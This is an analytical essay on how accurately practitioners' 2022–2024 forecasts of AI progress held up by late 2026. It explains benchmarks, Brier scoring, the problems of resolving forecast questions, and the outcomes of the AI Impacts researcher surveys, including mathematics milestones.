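# How Accurate Were Practitioners' Forecasts of Near-Term AI Progress, 2022–2024?

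## What was forecast, and how a forecast is scored

AI forecasting means assigning dates and probabilities to what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do. Between 2022 and 2024, many practitioners (people who build, study or professionally evaluate such systems) published forecasts precise enough to check later. Many of the dates had passed by December 2026, so we can assess whose probabilities were reliable, in which direction the forecasts erred, and why.

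AI researchers answered two large surveys, in 2022 and 2023, about milestones, meaning the first time AI achieves a described task, such as writing a good school essay. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Contestants predicted the state of the art, meaning the best score by any AI system, on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The public forecasting site Metaculus ran similar questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 participants in 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). Some were domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a subject. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments, who serve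 here as a comparison group. Industry analysts published yearly prediction lists, executives and researchers made public statements and a few bets, and AI Digest surveyed people at the end of 2024 about the year ahead. Other analysts made forecasts by extending measured trends. Organisers often combine many answers into one aggregate forecast, usually by taking the median or mean.

### The tests that recur

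MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is a broad exam of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly on what they called an educated guess.

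*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Its hard half consists of the questions that most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds to answer. Readers with no time limit, voting in groups of three, scored 93.5% overall and 89.1% on the hard half.

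MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and a program checks each final answer for an exact match. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports a rough human comparison, in which a handful of university students had one hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, losing marks only for small arithmetic errors. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. It is also a forecasting target, and forecasters are usually asked when an AI system will reach the gold-medal standard.

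FrontierMath is much harder. It consists of hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI lets the AI system being tested run Python code as it works.

The other four benchmarks test agents, systems that act on a computer instead of only answering questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent must edit the code so that it passes tests the agent cannot see. Professional developers screened the problems for fairness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Cybench has 40 hacking exercises from four professional-level competitions, and the agent must find a secret string in each. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) rates the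 exercises' difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. OSWorld has 369 everyday tasks in programs such as browsers, spreadsheets and mail clients. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people completed about 72% of them. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning research problems. Its scores can exceed 1, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so unlike the others it has no fixed maximum.

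### Close, unbiased, honest

People call a forecast accurate when they mean quite different things. They may mean that the central estimate was close. Steinhardt's contestants, for instance, expected 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022 and the result was about 68%, a miss of 11 points. But the size of the gap does not settle whether they had been honest about their uncertainty. Somebody who says "57, give or take 15" has allowed for 68, and somebody who says "57, give or take 4" has not. (The contestants had not.)

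Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, here by expecting progress to be slower or faster than it was. Only a series of forecasts can reveal it, and the result can depend on which questions are included. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias across 69 resolved questions, but the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and publication counts, and these errors cancelled out.

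Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five will happen.

For a numerical question, the outcome percentile records where the result fell in the forecaster's probability distribution. Suppose an engineer forecasts next year's best score on a test, giving a 50% chance that it will fall below 55%, a 90% chance that it will fall below 70%, and a 97% chance that it will fall below 78%. If the score is 78%, the outcome percentile is 97. One such result is weak evidence of poor calibration, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see a percentile that high about three times in a hundred. Over many unrelated questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. Percentiles mostly above 50 mean the forecaster expected too little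 progress, and percentiles bunched at both ends mean the ranges were too narrow. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, graded his own forecasts this way and found that the results fell at the 41st percentile on MATH and the 66th on MMLU, but warned that this was a sample of two. He also thought that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

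Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five milestones a 20% chance, and one of them happens. The squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for that milestone and 0.04 for each of the other four, so the average is 0.16. A forecaster who gave each milestone a 5% chance would average about 0.18, which is worse, even though those forecasts were closer on four of the five questions.

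A little algebra explains why. If the true chance of an event is *q*, somebody who states *p* can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is zero when *p* equals *q*, so on average forecasters can't improve their scores by reporting a probability above or below *q*. The second term depends only on the question and is largest when the event is as likely to happen as not. Comparing two forecasters' Brier scores is therefore fair only if both answered the same questions.

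### How scoring can mislead

Grading too soon is probably the easiest mistake to make with surveys. Imagine that researchers give each of 30 milestones a 10% chance of arriving within two years, and expect most of them in about a decade. Two years later, three have arrived, exactly as many as the researchers' probabilities implied. A grader who looks only at those three would count three forecasts that were too late and wrongly conclude that the researchers were too cautious. The other 27 can't yet show that anyone was too optimistic, because their expected dates haven't passed. A fair check compares the number of early arrivals with the number the stated probabilities implied. Ten arrivals out of 30 would be a real sign of bias, at least if the milestones were independent.

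For the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament, participants forecast the year in which AI would win a gold medal, and most expected it after 2025. In 2025, such a question can be settled only if the event has already happened, so this one could be among the settled cases only if most participants had forecast too late a date. The low probabilities they gave to such an early date still count against them.

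Any forecast that something will *not* happen by December is lopsided in the same way, because an event in July can refute it but nothing can confirm it until the year ends. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, the blog's author scored ten forecasts five months early because she believed one of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had clearly failed. On a second look, the case was more ambiguous.

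Short deadlines have the opposite effect. In 2023 the State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The report marked this a miss a year later, but the prediction has since come true, as State of AI Report's *Predictions* acknowledges. The report still defends its one-year deadline on the ground that a forecast has to be able to fail on timing. That seems right, but it means that its misses include some predictions that were only early.

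Several missed forecasts can come from a single surprise. In June 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, held the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics held the MATH record. A forecaster who underrated GPT-4 would have missed on both. Suppose that four results each have a 10% chance of landing above a forecaster's 90th percentile. All four will do so once in 10,000 times if they are independent, but once in ten if a single new model determines them all. Real benchmarks lie somewhere between those extremes, and nobody has a good estimate of where, which is a reason to be wary of any tally that treats each benchmark as a separate trial.

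The timing of one publication can determine how accurate a forecast looks. The first round of Steinhardt's contest resolved on the day that a new model, Minerva, raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3%. The contestants had forecast 12.7%, which would have looked slightly too optimistic if the paper had come out a day later. Forecasters also read one another's work, so agreement between two groups is weaker evidence than it looks. At least one tournament participant cited Steinhardt's earlier results as a warning against low numbers.

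Benchmark ceilings also distort forecast scores. If a forecaster expects 92% and the best system scores 100%, the error is only 8 points, however badly the forecaster misjudged the pace of progress. The same forecast could be too high by much more. Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, to predict the record at the start of 2025. The crowd's final forecast was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. The question stayed open until the last day, when forecasters could see that the record was already near the ceiling, so the small error is not very impressive. The record also cannot fall, because it is a running maximum, so a forecast of "no change" can be too low but never too high.

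The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%, and forecasters did not know what it was. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model did not reliably solve them. Engineers found material faults in 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. A system that solved every fair problem might therefore score only about 84%. Models could score higher, though, because they had seen some of the solutions in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set, so forecasts of FrontierMath scores made in 2024 were also for a partly faulty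 test.

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A forecast that looks further ahead may therefore refer to a benchmark that no longer measures progress when the forecast comes due.

### What exactly was the question?

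Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to decide what happened. That decision, called the resolution, depends on the wording of the question, which forecasters may have skimmed.

The standard example is whether a model may use a calculator. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool that runs code, while the record without one was 69.6%. A reader commenting on Steinhardt's post asked why such a result should not count. Someone who had helped collect the human scores replied that many competition problems become trivial if a program can try a thousand possibilities, and that the human contestants had no calculators either. In the Metaculus version of the question, the restriction appeared only in a comment from early 2022. The dispute recurred in 2025, when xAI reported scores for its Grok 4 model on two mathematics contests with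 Python available. Epoch AI objected in *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* that students take those contests by hand. The rules of FrontierMath, by contrast, allow Python.

Smaller differences can also change a result by several points. For the hard half of QuALITY, some Metaculus questions use an "SAT-style" score that deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer. A system that answers every question and gets 80% right scores about 73% on that scale. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so its figures and a developer's may not come from quite the same test.

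The widest gaps come from how the milestone is defined. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues cite this 69-year difference to show how much estimates depend on definitions. They add that the framing of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even with the same definition.

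Surveys of researchers often ask when a task will be feasible, whereas contests usually require a published result. If nobody has attempted the task, a grader has to guess whether it was feasible. The parties to a public bet on the Olympiad faced this problem. One of them, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, wanted the question to be whether an AI built before the contest was able to win gold, which he considered more precise than the alternatives. A rule that required an actual performance could exclude a capable system. A commenter on the same market suggested that the computation might not fit into a four-and-a-half-hour session, or that Google DeepMind might decide that a run on the 2025 problems cost too much.

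## The 2022 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when AI would reach the same 32 milestones. The first people to grade the forecasts found the 2016 answers surprisingly good and the 2022 answers very bad. The dates given in several of the 2022 forecasts have since passed, and both judgements now look too strong.

### The 2016 answers

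AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) drew responses from 352 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen milestones. Half estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half estimated the chance that each would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For both groups, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year, whether or not any lab would choose to.

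In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared the first half's answers with events up to February 2023. He judged that ten milestones had happened, where the forecasts implied about nine, and gave the panel a Brier score of 0.21.

The current score in his post is 0.21, but some copies still show his first figure, 0.19. According to an edit note on the post, he changed his mind two days after publishing about whether two milestones had been met: beating the best players at the strategy game StarCraft, and explaining the moves of a game-playing program. Only the second change, which is debatable, affected the score. The panel had given StarCraft a 50% chance, so its squared error was 0.25 whether or not it was met. The panel had given the explanation milestone a 10% chance, so counting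 it as met raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, the extra 0.80 adds 0.025 to the score, which accounts for the whole difference between the two figures.

That score is better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but not by much. Levermore found that the panel would have scored worse if all its dates had been 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or two-thirds as far away (0.29), so it had the overall pace about right. He also shuffled the dates among the milestones at random, got 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that researchers knew which areas would advance first. But his shuffle scored unusually badly, as the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every milestone the panel's average chance of 29% would have scored 0.22. So the researchers knew roughly how many milestones would be met, but rather less about which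 ones. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to the nearest of 10%, 50% and 90%, and he estimated that his simplifications made the score 5 to 10% worse. He judged that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Scott Alexander was more impressed in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He counted six milestones that the panel had dated too early and six too late. Its median date for a good high-school history essay was 2023, the year he judged that AI first wrote one. But that median covers only half the respondents, or about 22 people for each milestone. The other half gave the essay a 25% chance by 2026. When Alexander first wrote about the survey, on his blog Slate Star Codex (2017), he reported that the average forecast for the essay was ten years away, which would have meant 2026.

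Levermore could not score the half of the 2016 researchers who gave probabilities for fixed dates, because the first date, mid-2026, had not yet arrived. It has now passed. Their median probabilities add up to about 13 of the 32 milestones being met by then, and Alexander's table shows 11 met by June 2023, three years before the deadline. On these numbers, the researchers slightly underestimated the pace of progress, if anything.

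### The 2022 answers and their first grading

The 2022 survey was nearly an exact repeat of the 2016 one. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the organisers contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 of them (17%) answered at least some of the questions. About 6% had also taken part in 2016. AI Impacts told respondents the survey would take about 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the team's full account of the survey, explains that they kept all of the old milestones, including any that AI might already have reached.

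Alexander graded the answers in June 2023. Nine milestones, he wrote, had happened earlier than the median forecast, and none had happened later or on time. Eight of the nine had come before the date to which respondents gave even a 10% chance. He describes these eight as falling outside a 90% confidence interval, but the span between a 10% date and a 90% date covers only 80% of a forecast. (His table for the 2016 panel counts two more milestones as met, transcribing accented speech and rebuilding a filmed scene from a new angle, which his table for 2022 marks as not yet achieved.)

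Three of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey opened. Pluribus, a poker program, beat professional players in 2019, and all three of Alexander's judges agreed it was good enough to win the World Series of Poker. Respondents in 2022 forecast that milestone for 2027. The other two were sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes and writing simple Python programs, both of which Alexander dates to 2021.

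OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about four months after the survey closed. The judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The survey counted a milestone as feasible once a lab could build a system that met it within a year. The correct answer for these five was therefore zero years, because in July OpenAI was already less than a year from releasing ChatGPT.

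Alexander also compared the order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones with the order in which it reached them, and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. AI had not achieved the milestone they expected first, superhuman play at Angry Birds, a game in which players catapult birds at towers of blocks. The correlation could hardly have been high, because 16 of the 32 medians are the same year, 2027, so respondents as a group had given half of the milestones no order. Alexander also had actual dates for only nine of the 32.

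The finding that nothing came late is even weaker. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no forecast could have proved too optimistic by June 2023. For a fairer test, suppose respondents gave each of the 29 outstanding milestones a 10% chance of happening within the first year, which is probably generous to them. About three should then have happened, and Alexander counts six. If the milestones were independent, the chance of six or more would be about 6%. But one product accounts for five of the six, so the result is less surprising than that figure suggests. It is only weak evidence that respondents expected slower progress than occurred, at least in language.

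### How far to trust the rulings

Alexander calls it "hard and subjective" to work out when AI first achieved something. Levermore was 90% confident that the number of milestones met by early 2023 was between 7 and 15. The two graders disagreed about the history essay milestone, which Levermore thought AI had not yet met in February 2023.

The wording of the milestones causes much of the trouble. Grace and colleagues print the full text of each one, and it is often stricter or stranger than the short label. For the Python milestone, the system must write a program like quicksort, a standard sorting method, when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Language models were trained on many quicksort programs. If training data counts as something the system is given, the milestone is unmet, and a model trained on the web may never meet it. On a looser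 reading, "given" covers only what the user types, and models met the milestone in 2021.

The milestone on factual questions requires the system to answer better than an expert who has internet access, "having found the answers on the internet". ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out, so a strict grader would date this milestone later than 2022. The explanation milestone covers *any* computer game that a machine plays well, which is hard to establish by trying out a chatbot. But the explanation only has to feel complete to a layman, and the text does not require it to be true. Respondents expected this milestone in 2031, so the ruling that ChatGPT had met it by 2022 produced one of the largest errors in Alexander's table.

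Labels can also make a milestone sound harder than it is. Alexander's table describes one milestone as AI folding laundry as well as the best humans, but the survey text requires only the speed and quality of the median clothing shop employee.

The survey also asked what was feasible, but graders can see only what labs have done. Levermore acknowledged that this made his count conservative. This gap matters most for games, where success brings a lab little commercial reward.

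The milestones that AI had already met may have confused respondents. Someone who saw poker on a list of future achievements might reasonably have assumed that the organisers had a reason for not counting Pluribus, and answered for a harder version of the task. Alexander checked for this using the five ChatGPT milestones, which nobody had publicly achieved when the survey closed. Respondents did no better on them, so confusion was probably not the main reason for their errors. The results still do not show that the field as a whole was out of touch, because AI Impacts assigned milestones at random, and a computer vision specialist could easily have been asked about poker, translation, Go and laundry.

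### The forecasts that have come due

Six of the 2022 medians fell between 2024 and the middle of 2026. By December 2026 those forecasts could have failed in either direction.

| Milestone | 2022 median | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2024 | No known demonstration |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | 2025 | No known demonstration |
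| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
| Write simple Python programs such as quicksort | 2025 | Met in 2021, on the looser reading |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2025 | Met by 2023 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | mid-2026 | Met: 2022 on Alexander's ruling, later on a strict one |

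Angry Birds is the clearest case of a forecast that was too optimistic. The most recent direct evidence comes from *DeepPHY* (August 2025), a benchmark of physical reasoning. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared 14 of 34 levels (41%). A person with no special skill at the game cleared 22, and the milestone requires better play than the best humans. This evidence is limited because the models were general-purpose systems that nobody had trained for the game, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Nobody seems to have tried hard enough to settle whether a system built for Angry Birds could reach the milestone. One might well succeed, in which case the forecast that this would be feasible by 2024 could have been right.

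DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human StarCraft players in 2019. But it did not reliably beat the very best, and it received data directly from the game, while the milestone requires it to watch the screen. DeepMind then moved on to other work. AlphaStar came close to meeting the milestone, which Levermore at first counted as met before reversing himself.

The forecasts for the essay and the factual questions erred in the other direction and were too late. Even on Levermore's stricter view of early chatbots, language models were writing good school essays well before the end of 2025. Models that search the web could also answer simple factual questions before mid-2026, so the disputed launch-day ruling on ChatGPT does not change this conclusion.

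If the panel was well calibrated, about three of these six milestones should have happened by their median dates, and four did. Excluding the two that AI had met before the survey, two out of four did. Six forecasts are too few to prove anything, but these show no general tendency towards caution. As Levermore found with the 2016 answers, AI progressed faster than forecast in language and code, and slower in games.

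The six are also the milestones that respondents expected soonest, and the largest surprises were among those expected later. Twenty-two of the 32 median forecasts were for 2027 or earlier. These forecasts imply that about a dozen milestones would be met by about the end of 2026, roughly half of the 22 and one or two of the other ten. On Alexander's rulings, nine had already been met by June 2023, three and a half years earlier. AI had met three of those nine before the survey. Without those three, the forecasts imply ten or eleven arrivals by the end of 2026, and six had come by June 2023. That is still more than half of the expected arrivals in the first year of a four-and-a-half-year period. Respondents probably underestimated the pace of progress, but the error was concentrated in what language models could do.

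### Did respondents just name a habitual distance?

Alexander suggested a reason why one panel's forecasts looked so much better than the next's. Instead of forecasting a date, researchers may give whatever number of years sounds sensible, such as six for a task that seems hard but possible. A researcher who always says six years will name 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI first does the task in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five.

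The idea is a short-range version of Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that people always predict that human-level AI is about thirty years away. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) used the law to argue against a long-range forecast based on comparisons with the brain.

Alexander tested the idea on the 32 milestones. The median dates would have stayed the same between 2016 and 2022 if respondents had been forecasting fixed events and had learned nothing new, but would have moved six years later if respondents had habitually placed events the same number of years away. The median shift was three years later, halfway between the two. The mean shift was only about one year because three milestones, two of them in mathematics, moved 14 to 29 years earlier. Grace and colleagues, who combine the answers differently, compared 18 of the tasks and also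 found later dates for 15 of them.

The three-year figure, however, combines two groups of milestones whose dates slipped by quite different amounts. Eleven milestones had 2016 medians of 2023 or earlier, and their dates slipped by a median of five years, nearly the full six years between the surveys. Another fifteen had 2016 medians of 2026, exactly ten years out, and slipped by a median of one year. A fixed habit should have moved both groups' dates by the same amount.

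Most of the five-year slip also has an innocent explanation. The median forecasts from 2016 for laundry folding, telephone banking, StarCraft and Angry Birds fell between 2020 and 2022, but AI had done none of them by the summer of 2022. Anyone who had expected one of these by 2021 and was learning from the evidence had to name a later date in 2022, however carefully they thought about it.

The most common median forecast also changed, from ten years in 2016, when it applied to 15 of the milestones, to five years in 2022, when it applied to 16. If respondents habitually placed milestones a fixed number of years away, that number had halved. A preference for round numbers would explain the clustering just as well, and would also explain why the dates carried so little information about which task AI would achieve first.

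The forecasts of human-level AI also do not follow Platt's law, under which the predicted date is always about thirty years away. Respondents in 2016 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Grace (2022) reported a figure of 37 years for the 2022 survey, so the date hardly moved, from 2061 to about 2060. Over the same six years, the date for automating every occupation, which sounds like much the same event, slipped 26 years, from 2138 to 2164. Estimates in the wider debate have not stayed thirty years away either. Alexander's later retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

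Habit may still explain a smaller set of answers. In 2016, researchers estimated that AI was three years away from succeeding at poker and four and a half years away from sorting unfamiliar images. AI had done both by 2022, but a new group of researchers that year estimated that poker was five years away and image sorting three.

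## The 2023 survey of AI researchers, scored to the end of 2026

AI Impacts put its questions to a much larger group in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out. Respondents gave AI even odds of proving publishable theorems by 2045 and of solving a famous open problem by 2050. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. No other forecast in the survey has missed by as much, and some of the forecasts about robots may still turn out to be too optimistic.

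### From 2,778 people to one date

The organisers collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they had 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The organisers offered each participant $50.

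To see how respondents differed from non-respondents, Grace and colleagues looked up samples of both. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Companies build the strongest models, so the survey may have missed some of the people best placed to predict progress. But most of the background factors that Grace and colleagues checked had no clear link with the dates respondents gave for human-level AI.

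The survey covered 39 tasks: the 32 from earlier rounds and seven new ones, mostly in software and AI research. Each respondent saw four, so each task drew about 250 estimates. As before, "feasible" meant that a leading lab could do the task within a year.

Each estimate consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, a respondent might give a task a 10% chance within two years, 50% within six and 90% within twenty. The organisers fitted each respondent's three points with a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. They then averaged the curves, and the published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

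A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the worst fits matched two of a person's answers and missed the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But the overall results hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every answer exactly.

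How the curves are combined matters more. Adamczewski compared the mean of the curves with their median on six questions about jobs and human-level AI. The mean gave higher probabilities for early dates on all six, because a minority of respondents who expected early dates pulled it up. If the same is true of the 39 tasks, the published forecasts give higher probabilities for the next few years than the typical respondent did.

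Averaging the years themselves would have been misleading because some people answered "never", which the organisers recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

### The same question asked two ways

As in 2016, half of the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed periods. The first group put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. Someone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast in either format.

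The gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 20 years. Among those who named probabilities, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. The gap also appears for ordinary jobs. The median respondent who named probabilities gave a 50% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those who named years, about 85% put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

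Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so the organisers weighted them equally. The difference complicates scoring. The shortest period in the fixed-period questions was ten years, so half the sample never gave a probability for any date before October 2033. For those respondents, anything the published curves imply about 2026 comes from the shape of the gamma distribution.

The wording of the questions probably doesn't fully explain the large errors in mathematics. For human-level AI, the respondents who named years gave a wait about 30% shorter than the combined figure of 24 years. If the same proportion applied to the famous open problem, their median would fall in about 2042 instead of 2050, still sixteen years after the Riemann proof.

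### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over that period, the median dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Because more than a year had passed between surveys, the average predicted wait from the survey date shortened by about two years.

Forecasts of broader automation moved much further. The date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for automating AI researchers' own jobs moved about 25 years earlier. Respondents do not seem to have based their long-range dates on their forecasts for individual tasks.

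The changes also varied by task. The expected wait for AI to write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list fell by more than half, bringing the expected date to about 2030, according to AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who named years and found a statistically significant change for only seven of the 32 tasks. Most of the seven involved speech, writing or answering questions, areas where chatbots had just improved. The expected wait for AI to prove publishable theorems differed by less than a tenth of a year between the two surveys, though with a margin of about seven years either way.

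Respondents adjusted their forecasts to the progress they had seen, so they hardly changed their forecasts for mathematics. This was understandable, because chatbots in 2023 wrote fluently but made elementary mistakes in mathematics. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through long chains of steps before they answer, did not appear publicly until September 2024. The largest surprise of the next three years came in mathematics.

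### Thirteen milestones in December 2026

Grace and colleagues give the exact number of years for the six tasks that respondents put more than ten years away. (In their January 2024 preprint, they wrote that there were four such tasks but listed six. They corrected the number in the journal version.) They plot the medians for the other tasks without printing the values, but the chart lists the tasks in order of date. That order and the few dates in the text are enough to place each median within a few years.

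| Milestone | What the wording requires | 2023 median | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist-style song | Experienced listeners cannot tell it from a new song by that artist | By 2028 | Probably feasible; no test on these terms |
| Payment website | Build the whole site from specifications, "without more input from humans" | By 2028 | Probably met; no formal test |
| Fine-tune a language model | Download an open model and raise its score on a chosen benchmark, with no more input | By 2028 | Met: agents did this in tests in 2025 |
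| Fold laundry | Match the median clothing shop employee for speed and quality | About 2030 or earlier | No clear demonstration |
| Assemble Lego | Build any set from its instructions, with general-purpose hardware | About 2030–2033 | No known demonstration |
| Putnam competition | Do as well as the best human entrants | About 2030–2033 | Met in 2025: 118 points out of 120 |
| 5 km race | Beat the fastest human runners through city streets, on two legs | About 2030–2033 | Met on pace in April 2026 |
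| Find and patch a security flaw | Do so in an open-source project with over 100,000 users, with no more input | About 2030–2033 | Met in 2025, in a government contest |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | Meet the standards of an established replication challenge, with no more input | 2035 | Probably met, at least for some papers |
| Wire a house | Install the wiring of a new home from a one-sentence request, with no more input | 2040 | No known demonstration |
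| Write a machine-learning paper | Do the study and write it up well enough for a leading conference, with no more input | 2042 | Disputed |
| Publishable theorems | "Routinely and autonomously" prove them, and also come up with them | 2045 | Proofs met; choice of theorems less clear |
| Long-standing unsolved problem | Solve one from a list, with no more input | 2050 | Met by the Riemann proof, if people did not guide it |

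The definition of feasibility makes milestones easier to meet, because a task that a lab could complete by December 2027 already counts as feasible in December 2026. But all seven of the milestones added in 2023 also rule out further human input, which makes them harder to meet. Developers often publish a result without saying exactly what their staff did to produce it, so many rulings depend on a detail that outsiders can't check.

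### Mathematics

The Putnam is a yearly mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, with twelve problems worth ten points each. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human entrant scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, so some solutions might have been in the training data. That is much less of a concern for the December 2025 contest, where AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom, produced machine-checked proofs for all twelve problems, though it finished some after the exam had closed.

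The milestone has no time limit, so both results count. The survey's median forecast was about 2030 or later, which was at least four years too late. If a lab could have begun the work a year earlier, the milestone was feasible by the end of 2024.

Respondents thought AI would take about 15 years longer to solve research problems, which have no known answers, than contest problems. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions within a couple of months, with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof checkers. The count comes from a table that one of the blog author's AI assistants compiled, and she describes the theorems as esoteric. Still, these results show that the Riemann proof three months later was not an isolated success.

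The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the survey gives as examples of what would count. The remaining question is how much people contributed. Under the survey's wording, people may draw up the list of problems and presumably start the system, but a proof would not count if mathematicians supplied the strategy or rescued a failed attempt. Even a strict grader would have to consider whether a leading lab could get an unaided solution to at least one problem on a long list by the end of 2027. After the events of 2026, it would be hard to argue that no leading lab could.

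Respondents put the theorem milestone five years earlier, which suggests it is easier, but it is more demanding in one way. The system must routinely think of the theorems as well as prove them, and although a new theorem is easy to state, it is hard to think of one that a top journal would want. Most of the celebrated results of 2026 answered questions that people had already posed.

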